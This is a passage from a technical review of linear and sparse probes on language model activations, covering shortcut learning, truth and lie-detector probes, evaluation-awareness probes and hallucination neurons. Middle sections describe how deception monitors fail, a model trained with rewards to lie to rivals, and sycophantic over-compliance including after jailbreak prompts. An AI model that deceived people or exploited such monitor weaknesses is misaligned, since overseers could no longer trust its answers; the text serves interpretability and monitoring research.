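4. Training finds the maximum-margin probe, whose boundary passes through the origin and lies as far as possible from the nearest training text.

The trained probe therefore gives $z_m$ non-zero weight. The first two premises favor the probe, since its features aren't mixed together and using $z_m$ can't improve its training accuracy.

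The proof starts with the probe that uses only $z_p$ and tilts its boundary slightly towards $z_m$. Every margin point is then further from the boundary, because $z_m$ agrees with its label. Some other texts may be closer than before, but they started further away than the margin points. The smallest distance therefore grows, so the original probe didn't have the maximum margin.

Here is a small example, where $z_p$ measures how clearly a text is about a politician and $z_m$ how political its topic is:

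| Training text | $z_p$ | $z_m$ | Distance from boundary, $z_p$ only | Distance, maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known politician, political article | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Famous politician, cooking article | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Little-known actor, cooking article | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Famous actor, political article | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

The maximum-margin probe gives $z_p$ and $z_m$ equal weight, although $z_m$ alone classifies only two of the four texts correctly. This probe and one that uses only $z_p$ both have perfect training accuracy. But a new cooking article about a little-known politician ($z_p = 1$, $z_m = -1$) lies exactly on the maximum-margin boundary, and a slightly less political one would lie on the wrong side. The probe that uses only $z_p$ would classify both articles correctly.

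Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution if it trains long enough on separable data. A very strong L2 penalty would fix this example, because the average of $z_m$ is the same in both classes. It wouldn't help if the correlated property differed between the classes on average, as "not" does in the opening example.

Kumar and colleagues tested how this affects methods that try to delete a property from a model's activations. One such method trains a probe for the property, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats. They applied it to classifiers they had trained not to use the property, so a correct deletion should have changed nothing. The tasks included detecting contradictions between sentences, with the presence of negation words as the property to delete, and detecting the sentiment of tweets, with the author's race as the property to delete. They also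 varied how often the task label and the property label agreed, from 50% of texts (no correlation) to 100%.

On the contradiction task, repeated deletion reduced the classifier to guessing at every level of correlation except zero. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. These final accuracies are only loosely informative about any single probe, because enough deletions eventually destroy everything in the activations. A more direct measure is accuracy in the minority groups, the texts where the usual correlation breaks. Kumar and colleagues define a spuriousness score

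$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy in the minority groups}}{\text{a clean probe's accuracy in the minority groups}}\,\right|,$$

where the clean probe trains only on texts that share one value of the correlated property. In their artificial dataset, where longer sentences tended to contain number words, this score came close to 1 for the sentence-length probes of the early rounds. Those probes were almost useless wherever length and number words disagreed.

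### Restricting the probe to a few units

In the politician example, a search with $k=1$ would solve the problem, because a threshold on $z_p$ classifies all four texts correctly and a one-unit probe can't also use $z_m$. However, a polysemantic unit may already combine the two properties.

The same restriction makes things worse if the intended property is distributed and the correlated one is localised. Suppose 50 units each predict truth with 60% accuracy, while a single unit that detects a final full stop predicts it with 80% accuracy because of how someone collected the texts. If all the units have independent, normally distributed noise, the accuracies are:

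| Probe | On similar texts | On texts where the full-stop pattern reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Best single unit (full stop) | 80% | 20% |
| All 51 units | 98% | 90% |

It would take twelve truth units to predict more accurately than the full-stop unit alone, so a search for the sparsest predictor finds the full-stop shortcut first. The dense probe also uses this shortcut, but the truth units together have more effect on its output.

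Kantamneni and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. A dense probe had picked up a similar cue, and punctuation produced its strongest responses across 2.8 million tokens of other text. Another feature predicted with an AUC of 0.78 whether a headline dated from the Obama administration, although it seemed to respond to strings of numbers.

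Sparsity made the mistake with punctuation easier to notice, since one feature is easier to inspect than thousands of weights, but it didn't cause the mistake. Removing features that look irrelevant doesn't necessarily make a probe robust. When Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by relevance and kept only the top-ranked one, AUC on shifted data rose by 0.02 on one task and 0.05 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it. The main problem was that relevant features were too narrow, like the "living room" feature that didn't respond to French.

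*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difficulty with answerability, meaning whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. The researchers searched Gemma 2 for single features that predicted answerability on one reading-comprehension dataset. The best features were about 80% accurate there, compared with about 90% for a dense probe. On other datasets, results varied greatly for both. Adding features improved accuracy on the original dataset but not on new ones. Good features for some of the new datasets existed in the model, but the search had not selected them because the original dataset provided no basis for choosing them.

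### Comparing the probe with the text itself

One way to detect shortcuts is to train a classifier on surface features of the text, without using the model under study. If this classifier predicts the label as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model represents anything more abstract.

*Excess Separability* develops this control for detecting whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. A probe that separates the suspect questions from new ones may only be detecting that different people wrote the two sets. Florian Braun, who wrote the paper, therefore gives the surface classifier every surface feature he could assemble: averaged token embeddings, short character sequences, counts such as length and punctuation, and how predictable each question is to an independent model that hasn't seen it.

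Braun's simulations show that subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's can badly mislead. With no contamination, a test for a positive difference gave a false alarm 3% of the time when the surface classifier had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. There were only a few hundred texts, so the larger classifier was harder to fit. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, which made the probe look better by comparison. Braun instead tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, so that a constant baseline cancels out. This test detected nothing in real models, including some with deliberately contaminated training data. One apparent detection went from $p = 0.0075$ to $p = 0.0745$ once he allowed for uncertainty in a correction for surface differences. The method may be too insensitive to be useful yet, but the problem with subtraction applies to any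 surface control.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts the probe's score on a scale between a floor and a ceiling:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The floor is how well a simple description of the input can predict the property, and the ceiling is how well the full input can predict it. For published probes on language models, Garg mostly used counts of short character or word sequences to compute the floor and set the ceiling to 1.

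Probes on Llama-2's activations predict where places are in the world much better than the spelling of their names does, although spelling alone explains 61% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.61$). Within New York City, spelling alone scores 0.33, while the probes score 0.22 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 on the 70-billion one, so they may be reading little more than borough names and street numbers. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier given only the conversation reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-played, with instructions to reveal these attributes.

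Sycophancy probes have a similar weakness. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier based on word frequencies came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the probe on Gemma's responses and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama's.

A model may still represent a property that a classifier can predict accurately from the text alone. For example, a classifier using word counts can identify French almost perfectly, yet Pythia has French neurons whose removal worsens its predictions of French text. In such cases, finding out what the model represents requires different texts or an intervention on the model.

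### Truth probes that follow instructions instead

Shortcuts are particularly harmful in truth and deception probes because researchers hope to use these probes to monitor language models. In both a model's training and the probe's dataset, truth tends to correlate with many other properties of a statement, including whether it is likely, agrees with the speaker's beliefs or complies with instructions.

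These probes can transfer well between datasets. Garg re-examined probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on statements comparing numbers. A classifier that saw only the wording of those statements was 97% to 99% accurate, so high accuracy on them means little. But the probes were also 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations, where the same kind of text classifier was only 49% accurate. The wording that predicts the answer in number comparisons doesn't help with translations, so the probes must detect something that both kinds of statement share.

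Even a probe trained on several kinds of statement may read a property other than truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes, including one trained on statements about cities and translations. They asked language models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, then checked whether the probes could separate the characters' false answers from the default assistant's true ones. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character's prompt. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt.

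They also built a compliance test, in which the correct answer always breaks an instruction. For example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The choices are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right ones. These are some of the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means that the probe ranks every false answer above every true one:

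| What the probe trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
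| The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight existing probes scored below chance on the compliance test. The eighth, which used a single question about being deceptive, scored 0.956 but ranked answers backwards in other tests. The first row of the table shows the limits of transfer between topics. Cities and translations are different subjects, but in both, the true statement is probably also the compliant reply for a model trained to be honest.

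Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe with added examples in which the system prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, so that the truthful answer broke the instruction. The probe's perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, because these examples targeted the confusion between truthfulness and compliance. Its high scores with the characters are more persuasive, because it wasn't trained on any of them.

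Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates the confusion in a simple game. The prompt contains a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally but flip for a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally conversations gets identical labels for both properties. In rival conversations the two are always opposite, so if the probe's AUC for the true bit is $a$, its AUC for the required answer is exactly $1-a$.

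Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. In the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally conversations had an AUC of 0.006 on rival ones. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score need not mean the model was hiding what it knew. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second probe had about twice as much training data. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe may only be reading a stored copy of it.

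Another of Jayabahu's results gives a stronger reason not to rely on held-out accuracy. Two probes on Llama-3.1-8B were both 100% accurate on new ally conversations, but on the same set of rival conversations, one had a truth AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. The ally data could not have shown which probe would still track truth in the rival conversations.

### Matched pairs, crossed designs and new domains

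Matched pairs change the property of interest and keep most of the text constant. A probe trained on them cannot use a topic, length or prompt that both texts share to tell them apart, but it can still use other differences that come with the change. The probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt shows both effects. It scored almost the same when von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the character's prompt (0.901 instead of 0.906), but it had the lowest AUC of all the probes on the compliance test.

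A crossed design breaks a suspected correlation directly by including all four combinations of the two properties. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used one to study probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which also differ in format. Devbunova rewrote user requests as benchmark-style questions and took casual test prompts from a dialogue dataset. The table shows how often each probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified a prompt as a test:

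| Probe's training data | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Real request, casual format | Real request, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four combinations | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was detecting the format. Formal writing without the benchmark structure had almost no effect on it, and Devbunova had matched the prompt lengths in the usual contrast. Training on all four combinations fixed the errors, but this doesn't establish that the new probe detects testing, because all the casual test prompts came from one dataset and the probe could have learned to recognise that dataset's dialogues.

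A probe's accuracy needs to be measured separately on the combinations where the cue and the property disagree. If a cue agrees with the property in 90% of texts, a probe that reads only the cue is 90% accurate overall and 0% accurate where the two disagree. When searching for a small subset of units, it is also better to cross the properties before the search than after it. In a balanced crossed dataset, the full-stop unit from the earlier example is 50% accurate, so a search that ranks units individually would rank it low. A search over combinations might still select it to cancel the effect of full stops on other units.

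Testing a probe on new domains can expose correlated properties that nobody thought to vary independently. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative statements classified these almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. Perhaps they were detecting whether two terms belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do even in the false statement "Paris is not in France". The problem disappeared in the middle layers, so the choice of layer can matter even when accuracy on the original dataset is the same.

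How well truth probes transfer depends on how the new domain differs from the training domain. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth, but a probe trained on "expectation-inverted" lies had an AUC of about 0.28 on those five types. A probe trained on all the domains did well on each. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes often failed to transfer between question-answering tasks, and attributes this to the model encoding truth differently in each task. A probe may fail to transfer because it learned a shortcut or because the property has no common encoding. In the 2026 study, the success of the probe trained on all domains favours the shortcut explanation.

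More varied training data helps probes transfer. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained on word definitions, which cover many topics, transferred better than probes trained on city locations.

No set of tests covers every correlation. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses the model's answer to "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly in von Klinski and colleagues' tests where truth conflicted with compliance, likelihood and a character's stated beliefs. When both answers came after the character's prompt, its AUC was 0.171, so it was probably tracking another property they hadn't identified.

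## Whether the chosen units are special: the case of hallucination neurons

A sparse probe can detect the intended property correctly on new texts and still give a false impression of where the model represents it. If many other units carry the same information, the search could have selected those instead. The best-studied example concerns hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models present as fact. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that a subset of fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons reliably predicts hallucinations. Several groups have since repeated the search or run similar ones.

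### How Gao and colleagues chose their neurons

A neuron with a large activation may still have little effect, because its output weights may be small. Gao and colleagues therefore measure how much each neuron contributes to the MLP output. At token $t$, neuron $j$ adds its activation $h_{j,t}$ times its column $w_j$ of the output matrix. Its contribution, which they call CETT, is the length of that vector divided by the length of the whole output $m_t$:

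$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{|h_{j,t}|\,\|w_j\|}{\|m_t\|}.$$

For example, a neuron with an activation of −2 and output weights of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 1. If the MLP output has length 20, the contribution is 0.05. The measure ignores direction, so an activation of +2 would give the same value.

The labels came from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the answer in each response. For each response, the researchers averaged every neuron's contribution over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens, which gave 4,000 training examples. Only the answer tokens of false answers counted as positive. Using the other three groups as negatives discourages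 selecting neurons that respond to any answer or to ordinary wording.

Sampling ten answers filters out questions that the model only sometimes gets wrong. It also means that the true and false answers come from different questions, some easy for the model and some hard. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar subjects could therefore predict the label without responding to whether an answer is false.

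Finally, Gao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to all the model's neurons at once. They call the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. They chose the penalty strength that maximized the sum of the regression's held-out accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed.

### Accuracy against random neurons

For the tests, the researchers sampled one answer per question and used equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They used NQ-Open (general questions) and BioASQ (biomedical questions) to test whether the probe works beyond TriviaQA. A fourth set asks about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with an invented name. Each cell below gives the accuracy with the selected neurons, then with the same number of random ones.

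| Model | Neurons selected | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.035% | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.001% | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
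| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The selected neurons outperform random neurons in 23 of 24 comparisons, by 14 to 20 points on TriviaQA. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where about nine selected neurons do worse than guessing. Results on invented entities are also the hardest to interpret, because a truthful reply presumably says that the thing doesn't exist and so reads very differently from a made-up answer. That could explain why even random neurons reach 80.9% in one model.

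Comparison with random neurons shows that the selected set does better than a typical set of the same size. This is only weak evidence that the set is unique, because other well-chosen sets might do as well.

Gao and colleagues did not compare their probe with a dense one, so their results don't show how much of the available information the few neurons capture. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, made a similar comparison with a different selection method. They ranked neurons by the difference in class means, scaled by the length of the output weights, on a separate dataset of simple facts. They then trained probes on TriviaQA, using activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

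Linear probes on about 4,000 selected neurons had AUCs of 0.802, 0.742 and 0.768 on Mistral, Qwen and Llama models. Dense linear probes on the final residual stream, with the same number of inputs, had AUCs of 0.762, 0.720 and 0.749. Probes on as few as 16 selected neurons also beat these dense probes. The final layer may not be the best one to read, but small neural networks trained on selected neurons also matched or slightly beat ones trained on the best layer. This is good evidence that a small set of neurons can detect hallucinations about as well as a whole layer. The signal also appears before the model says anything false, which fits the worry about hard questions.

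### How much of the sparsity comes from the method

An L1 probe returns few neurons even if many carry the signal. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, introduced the elastic net partly to fix weaknesses of the lasso. Zou's slides on the method list one of these weaknesses: the lasso can't select more predictors than there are observations. L1-penalized logistic regression has the same limit, so with 4,000 training examples, the search could have returned at most about 1.1% of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma-3-4B. A strong penalty reduces the number much further.

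A larger dataset gave a very different count. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, trained L1 probes on single layers of four models, three of them medical, using about 21,000 answers to medical questions. Their probes kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, or 15% to 27% of a layer. The studies differ in other ways too, but a figure like "less than 0.1%" depends on the amount of data and the L1 penalty as well as the model.

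### Scaling the neurons, and looking for them in base models

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was running. They expected this to affect over-compliance, the tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. Their four tests measured how often a model

- answered a question with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers;
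- followed false information in the prompt;
- abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it;
- gave harmful help after a jailbreak prompt, which is text written to get around safety training.

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor in all four tests, and more steeply in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. The rise wasn't always steady. For instance, as the factor increased, Gemma-3-4B abandoned its correct answers more often at first and then less often.

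This result links the neurons to more than factual errors, but Gao and colleagues don't report scaling random neurons for comparison. Nguyen's blog post *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons* partly fills this gap. Nguyen repeated the search on Gemma-3-4B and found 38 neurons, with a probe accuracy of 76.5%, close to the original 76.9%. Amplifying these neurons made the model follow false information 6.3 percentage points more often, while amplifying random neurons had no such effect. However, the neuron with the largest weight dropped out of the probe when Nguyen loosened the penalty, and it failed several causal tests.

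To find out when the neurons appear, Gao and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to the base models, which have not been instruction-tuned. The AUC was well above chance for all six models on all three datasets tested, and above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. Instruction tuning had also changed the weights of these neurons less than those of most others. The signal therefore seems to arise mainly in pre-training. These results don't show whether other neurons carry it too.

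### Why L1 picks one unit from a correlated group

If several units are identical, as in the earlier example with five duplicates, an L1 probe's loss is the same whichever copy it uses. Units that are only similar cause a related problem, because small random variations in the data determine which one the probe keeps.

Suppose units $A$ and $B$ have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and each has a true correlation of 0.59 with the property $z$. In a sample of 200 texts, chance might make these 0.60 for $A$ and 0.58 for $B$. If all three variables have mean 0 and variance 1, an L1-penalised linear regression minimises

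$$\tfrac12\,\text{mean}\,(z - w_A A - w_B B)^2 + \lambda\,(|w_A| + |w_B|).$$

Let $\lambda = 0.4$. With $A$ alone in the model, its best weight is $0.60 - 0.40 = 0.20$. $B$ gets a nonzero weight only if its correlation with $z$, after subtracting what $A$ already accounts for, exceeds $\lambda$. The remaining correlation is $0.58 - 0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.39$, just below 0.4, so $B$ gets a weight of exactly zero. In another sample, the two neurons' correlations with $z$ might be swapped.

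| Penalty | Sample | Weight of $A$ | Weight of $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $A$ slightly ahead | 0.20 | 0 |
| L1 | $B$ slightly ahead | 0 | 0.20 |
| L2, equal to $0.2\,(w_A^2 + w_B^2)$ | $A$ slightly ahead | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Both | $A$ slightly ahead | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Either L1 result predicts about as well as both units together, so the first sample doesn't show that only $A$ carries the property. The elastic net, in the last row, keeps both units.

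Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) point out in *A Stable Lasso* that if an irrelevant predictor is strongly correlated with relevant ones, the lasso may be unable to tell them apart, no matter how much data or what penalty is used.

Counting how often the search selects each unit across many resamples can also mislead, because similar units can replace each other in the selection. For example, if we add a unit $C$ that is independent of $A$ and $B$ and has a correlation of 0.50 with the property, L1 selects $C$ in nearly every sample but selects $A$ and $B$ in only about two-thirds of samples each. $C$ would then rank first, although it's the weakest predictor of the three.

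### Repeating the search on Gemma

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the original method has this problem. They ran the search separately on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, using Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. In the main runs, each search returned two to nine neurons. On Gemma, the AUCs were 0.811 for TriviaQA, 0.974 for BioASQ and 0.628 for NQ-Open.

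Cavus and colleagues say their results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the figures they compare measure different things. Their "gap" of 0.311 on TriviaQA is the AUC minus 0.5. The original gap of 0.149 is the accuracy of the selected neurons minus that of random neurons, which were already 62% accurate. The original BioASQ result also came from a probe trained on TriviaQA, whereas theirs came from one trained on BioASQ.

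Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false answers, allows a closer comparison. The original gaps that Cavus and colleagues cite match those for Gemma-3-4B, so both columns below are for the same model, although they describe the original gaps as coming from a different model family.

| Probe trained on TriviaQA, tested on | Gao and colleagues, accuracy | Cavus and colleagues, balanced accuracy |
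|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 65.3% |

On this scale, the new results are better on one dataset and worse on two. Even this comparison is rough because the labels differed. Both groups trained only on questions with ten right or ten wrong answers, although Cavus and colleagues describe their labels as stricter. More importantly, Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so a question that the model declined ten times would count as a hallucination, whereas Gao and colleagues excluded such questions. Detection still clearly replicates, but not more strongly than before.

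### Five diagnostics

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for any claim that a behaviour is localised in a few neurons. The first three ask whether the search could easily have returned different neurons. These are the results for Gemma, using a repeat of the TriviaQA search that returned ten neurons instead of nine:

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Average overlap between resamples | Also among the top neurons of an L2 probe |
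|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

In the first check, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had at least one close relative that the probe left out, as one would expect if L1 had picked single members of correlated groups. But two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variance, so the relative may not be a full substitute. Cavus and colleagues didn't test this by putting the relatives into the probe. They also don't report how many random neurons have such a relative, so the selected ones may not be unusual in this respect.

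For the second check, they repeated the search on five bootstrap resamples, which draw examples from the training set with replacement. The selected neurons had an average overlap of 0.47 on the measure used earlier to compare rankings of BERT units. For two lists of ten, that means about six shared neurons. This is far more than chance would give among 348,160 neurons, but the selection is still unstable for data drawn from the same 2,000 questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, got almost the same average, 0.467, when they reran their own L1 searches with different random seeds.

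The third check replaces the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty and takes the same number of top-ranked neurons. Only 0% to 25% of the neurons chosen with L1 are among them. As with the five duplicates earlier, an L2 probe can rank every neuron in a correlated group below one that is uncorrelated with the others. The disagreement therefore suggests redundancy and doesn't show that either list is wrong.

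The fourth check is an intervention. Setting the nine TriviaQA neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on 500 questions from 0.496 to 0.472, while doing the same to random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 0.482. The 2.4-point drop is statistically significant, but the test compared the selected neurons with no intervention, not with the random neurons. The difference between selected and random neurons is one point, or about five questions in 500. In MedGemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on BioASQ from 0.486 to 0.477, while suppressing random ones raised it to 0.504, a larger change. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the effect goes beyond random baselines, but these results support this only weakly.

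It is also odd that suppressing neurons that supposedly promote hallucination made the model wrong more often. Perhaps the model guessed less and so missed some answers it would have got right by luck, which would fit the link with over-compliance.

Other interventions had even less effect on factual errors. When Vaddi and Vaddi set their selected neurons to zero in three models, the hallucination rate changed by 0.2 percentage points, which wasn't significant. Vankadaru and colleagues found no significant advantage over random neurons in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset, although some of their tests included few hallucinations. The evidence is better for an effect on compliance than for one on factual accuracy, and both effects are small.

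### Different neurons, similar predictions

The fifth check compares the neurons found on different datasets. On Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ searches shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron was in all three lists. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was in Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ lists and in MedGemma's BioASQ list. Four shared neurons would be very unlikely if the neurons were chosen at random, but a method that favours neurons with large contributions would also tend to return the same ones.

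Probes can transfer without sharing neurons. The AUCs below are for Gemma:

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The NQ-Open probe ranked BioASQ answers quite well using neurons that the BioASQ search hadn't selected. This is the most direct evidence in the study that more than one set of neurons carries the information. The same probe's balanced accuracy on BioASQ was only 0.540, however, because the threshold learned on NQ-Open did not suit BioASQ.

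Probes transferred much worse between more varied tasks. Vaddi and Vaddi trained L1 probes in six domains, including law, financial sentiment, moral judgement and vulnerable computer code, on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. They conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains.

The format of the tasks could explain part of this. Transfer was best between law and science (0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other), which were the only two multiple-choice tasks, though Vaddi and Vaddi attribute it to structured reasoning. Some probes did far worse than chance in a new domain, with an AUC as low as 0.210 between code and moral judgement, both of which have yes-or-no answers. If a model says "yes" too often in one task and "no" too often in another, a neuron that tracks "yes" will predict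 errors in the first and correct answers in the second. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 examples.

### When random sets catch up

If information is spread over many neurons, a large enough random set should contain most of it. Derogar Odolou and colleagues tested this by comparing sets of their 4 to 256 top-ranked neurons with 250 random sets drawn from the same layers. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons always did better than the random average, and the gap was largest for the smallest sets. On the dataset used for the ranking, random sets of about 4,000 neurons did slightly better than selected ones in all three models (0.829 vs. 0.825 in Mistral).

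Vankadaru and colleagues found the same pattern within single layers. Selected neurons outperformed random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and random sets caught up at around 300 neurons. In every model, a probe on 500 random neurons also beat a probe on the full layer.

| Model | Best selected set | 500 random neurons | Full layer | Knowing only the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.72 |
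| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.67 |

The last column, calculated from the published error rates, is a reason for caution. The study pools four sets of questions, and Meditron's error rate ranges from 5% on one set to 74% on another. A classifier given only the set each question came from would have an AUC of 0.77. For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, random neurons may therefore be detecting the type of question. The result for Llama is more convincing, because its probes do much better than such a classifier and work well within each set.

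The ranking of neurons also depends on the measure and the token position. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked neurons by a raw activation value and then by their contribution to the MLP output. Probes on the two measures had almost identical AUCs, but the two top-50 lists shared only about one to four neurons. The top 50 also changed almost completely between two token positions, even though the linear CKA between the positions, computed on 500 top neurons, was 0.86 to 0.95.

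Small sets of neurons predict hallucinations, and choosing them carefully matters when the set is very small. But the evidence is against the predictive information having a unique location. A list of H-Neurons is better understood as one efficient sample from a larger, partly redundant group, and another penalty, dataset or measure of activity would produce a different list. Nobody has measured how large that group is. None of these studies removed the selected neurons and searched again, as iterated lasso does. Doing so would show how many separate sets of about ten neurons predict equally well.

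## Whether the model uses the units that were found

Even if every search returned the same few neurons, the model might not use them. For example, the hallucination neurons predicted factual errors fairly well, but setting them to zero barely changed how often the models made such errors.

### Readable information with no effect

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example of a model that encodes a property perfectly but whose choice of answer never depends on it. The model's final state is the property $Z$, which equals 0 or 1. The model chooses whichever of two answers has the higher logit, the score that it converts into a probability. The first answer's logit is always 0, and the second's is $Z - 2$, which is either −2 or −1. The model therefore always chooses the first answer, even though $Z$ can be determined from the second logit alone.

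The property still has an effect if the model samples its answer instead of taking the highest logit. The second answer's probability then rises from 12% to 27% when $Z$ changes from 0 to 1. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on which output the researcher measures.

Trained models also hold information that doesn't reach their answers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a language model chose the wrong candidate answer. In one test, a linear probe on the final layer still identified the right candidate 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

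*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the image patches that showed the objects, but overwriting those patches' activations no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, overwriting them flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little information about the count from them.

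An intervention tests use directly, by changing the chosen units and comparing the outputs. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) distinguishes four ways to change a set of neurons:

- Zero ablation sets them to zero.
- Mean ablation sets them to their average over a separate set of prompts.
- Resampling gives them the values they take on a different prompt.
- Patching gives them their values from a prompt that the researcher has picked, for instance one with a plural subject instead of a singular one.

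The study measures the effect as the change in a margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of an alternative. A margin can show an effect too small to change the answer, as in the example with $Z$.

### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

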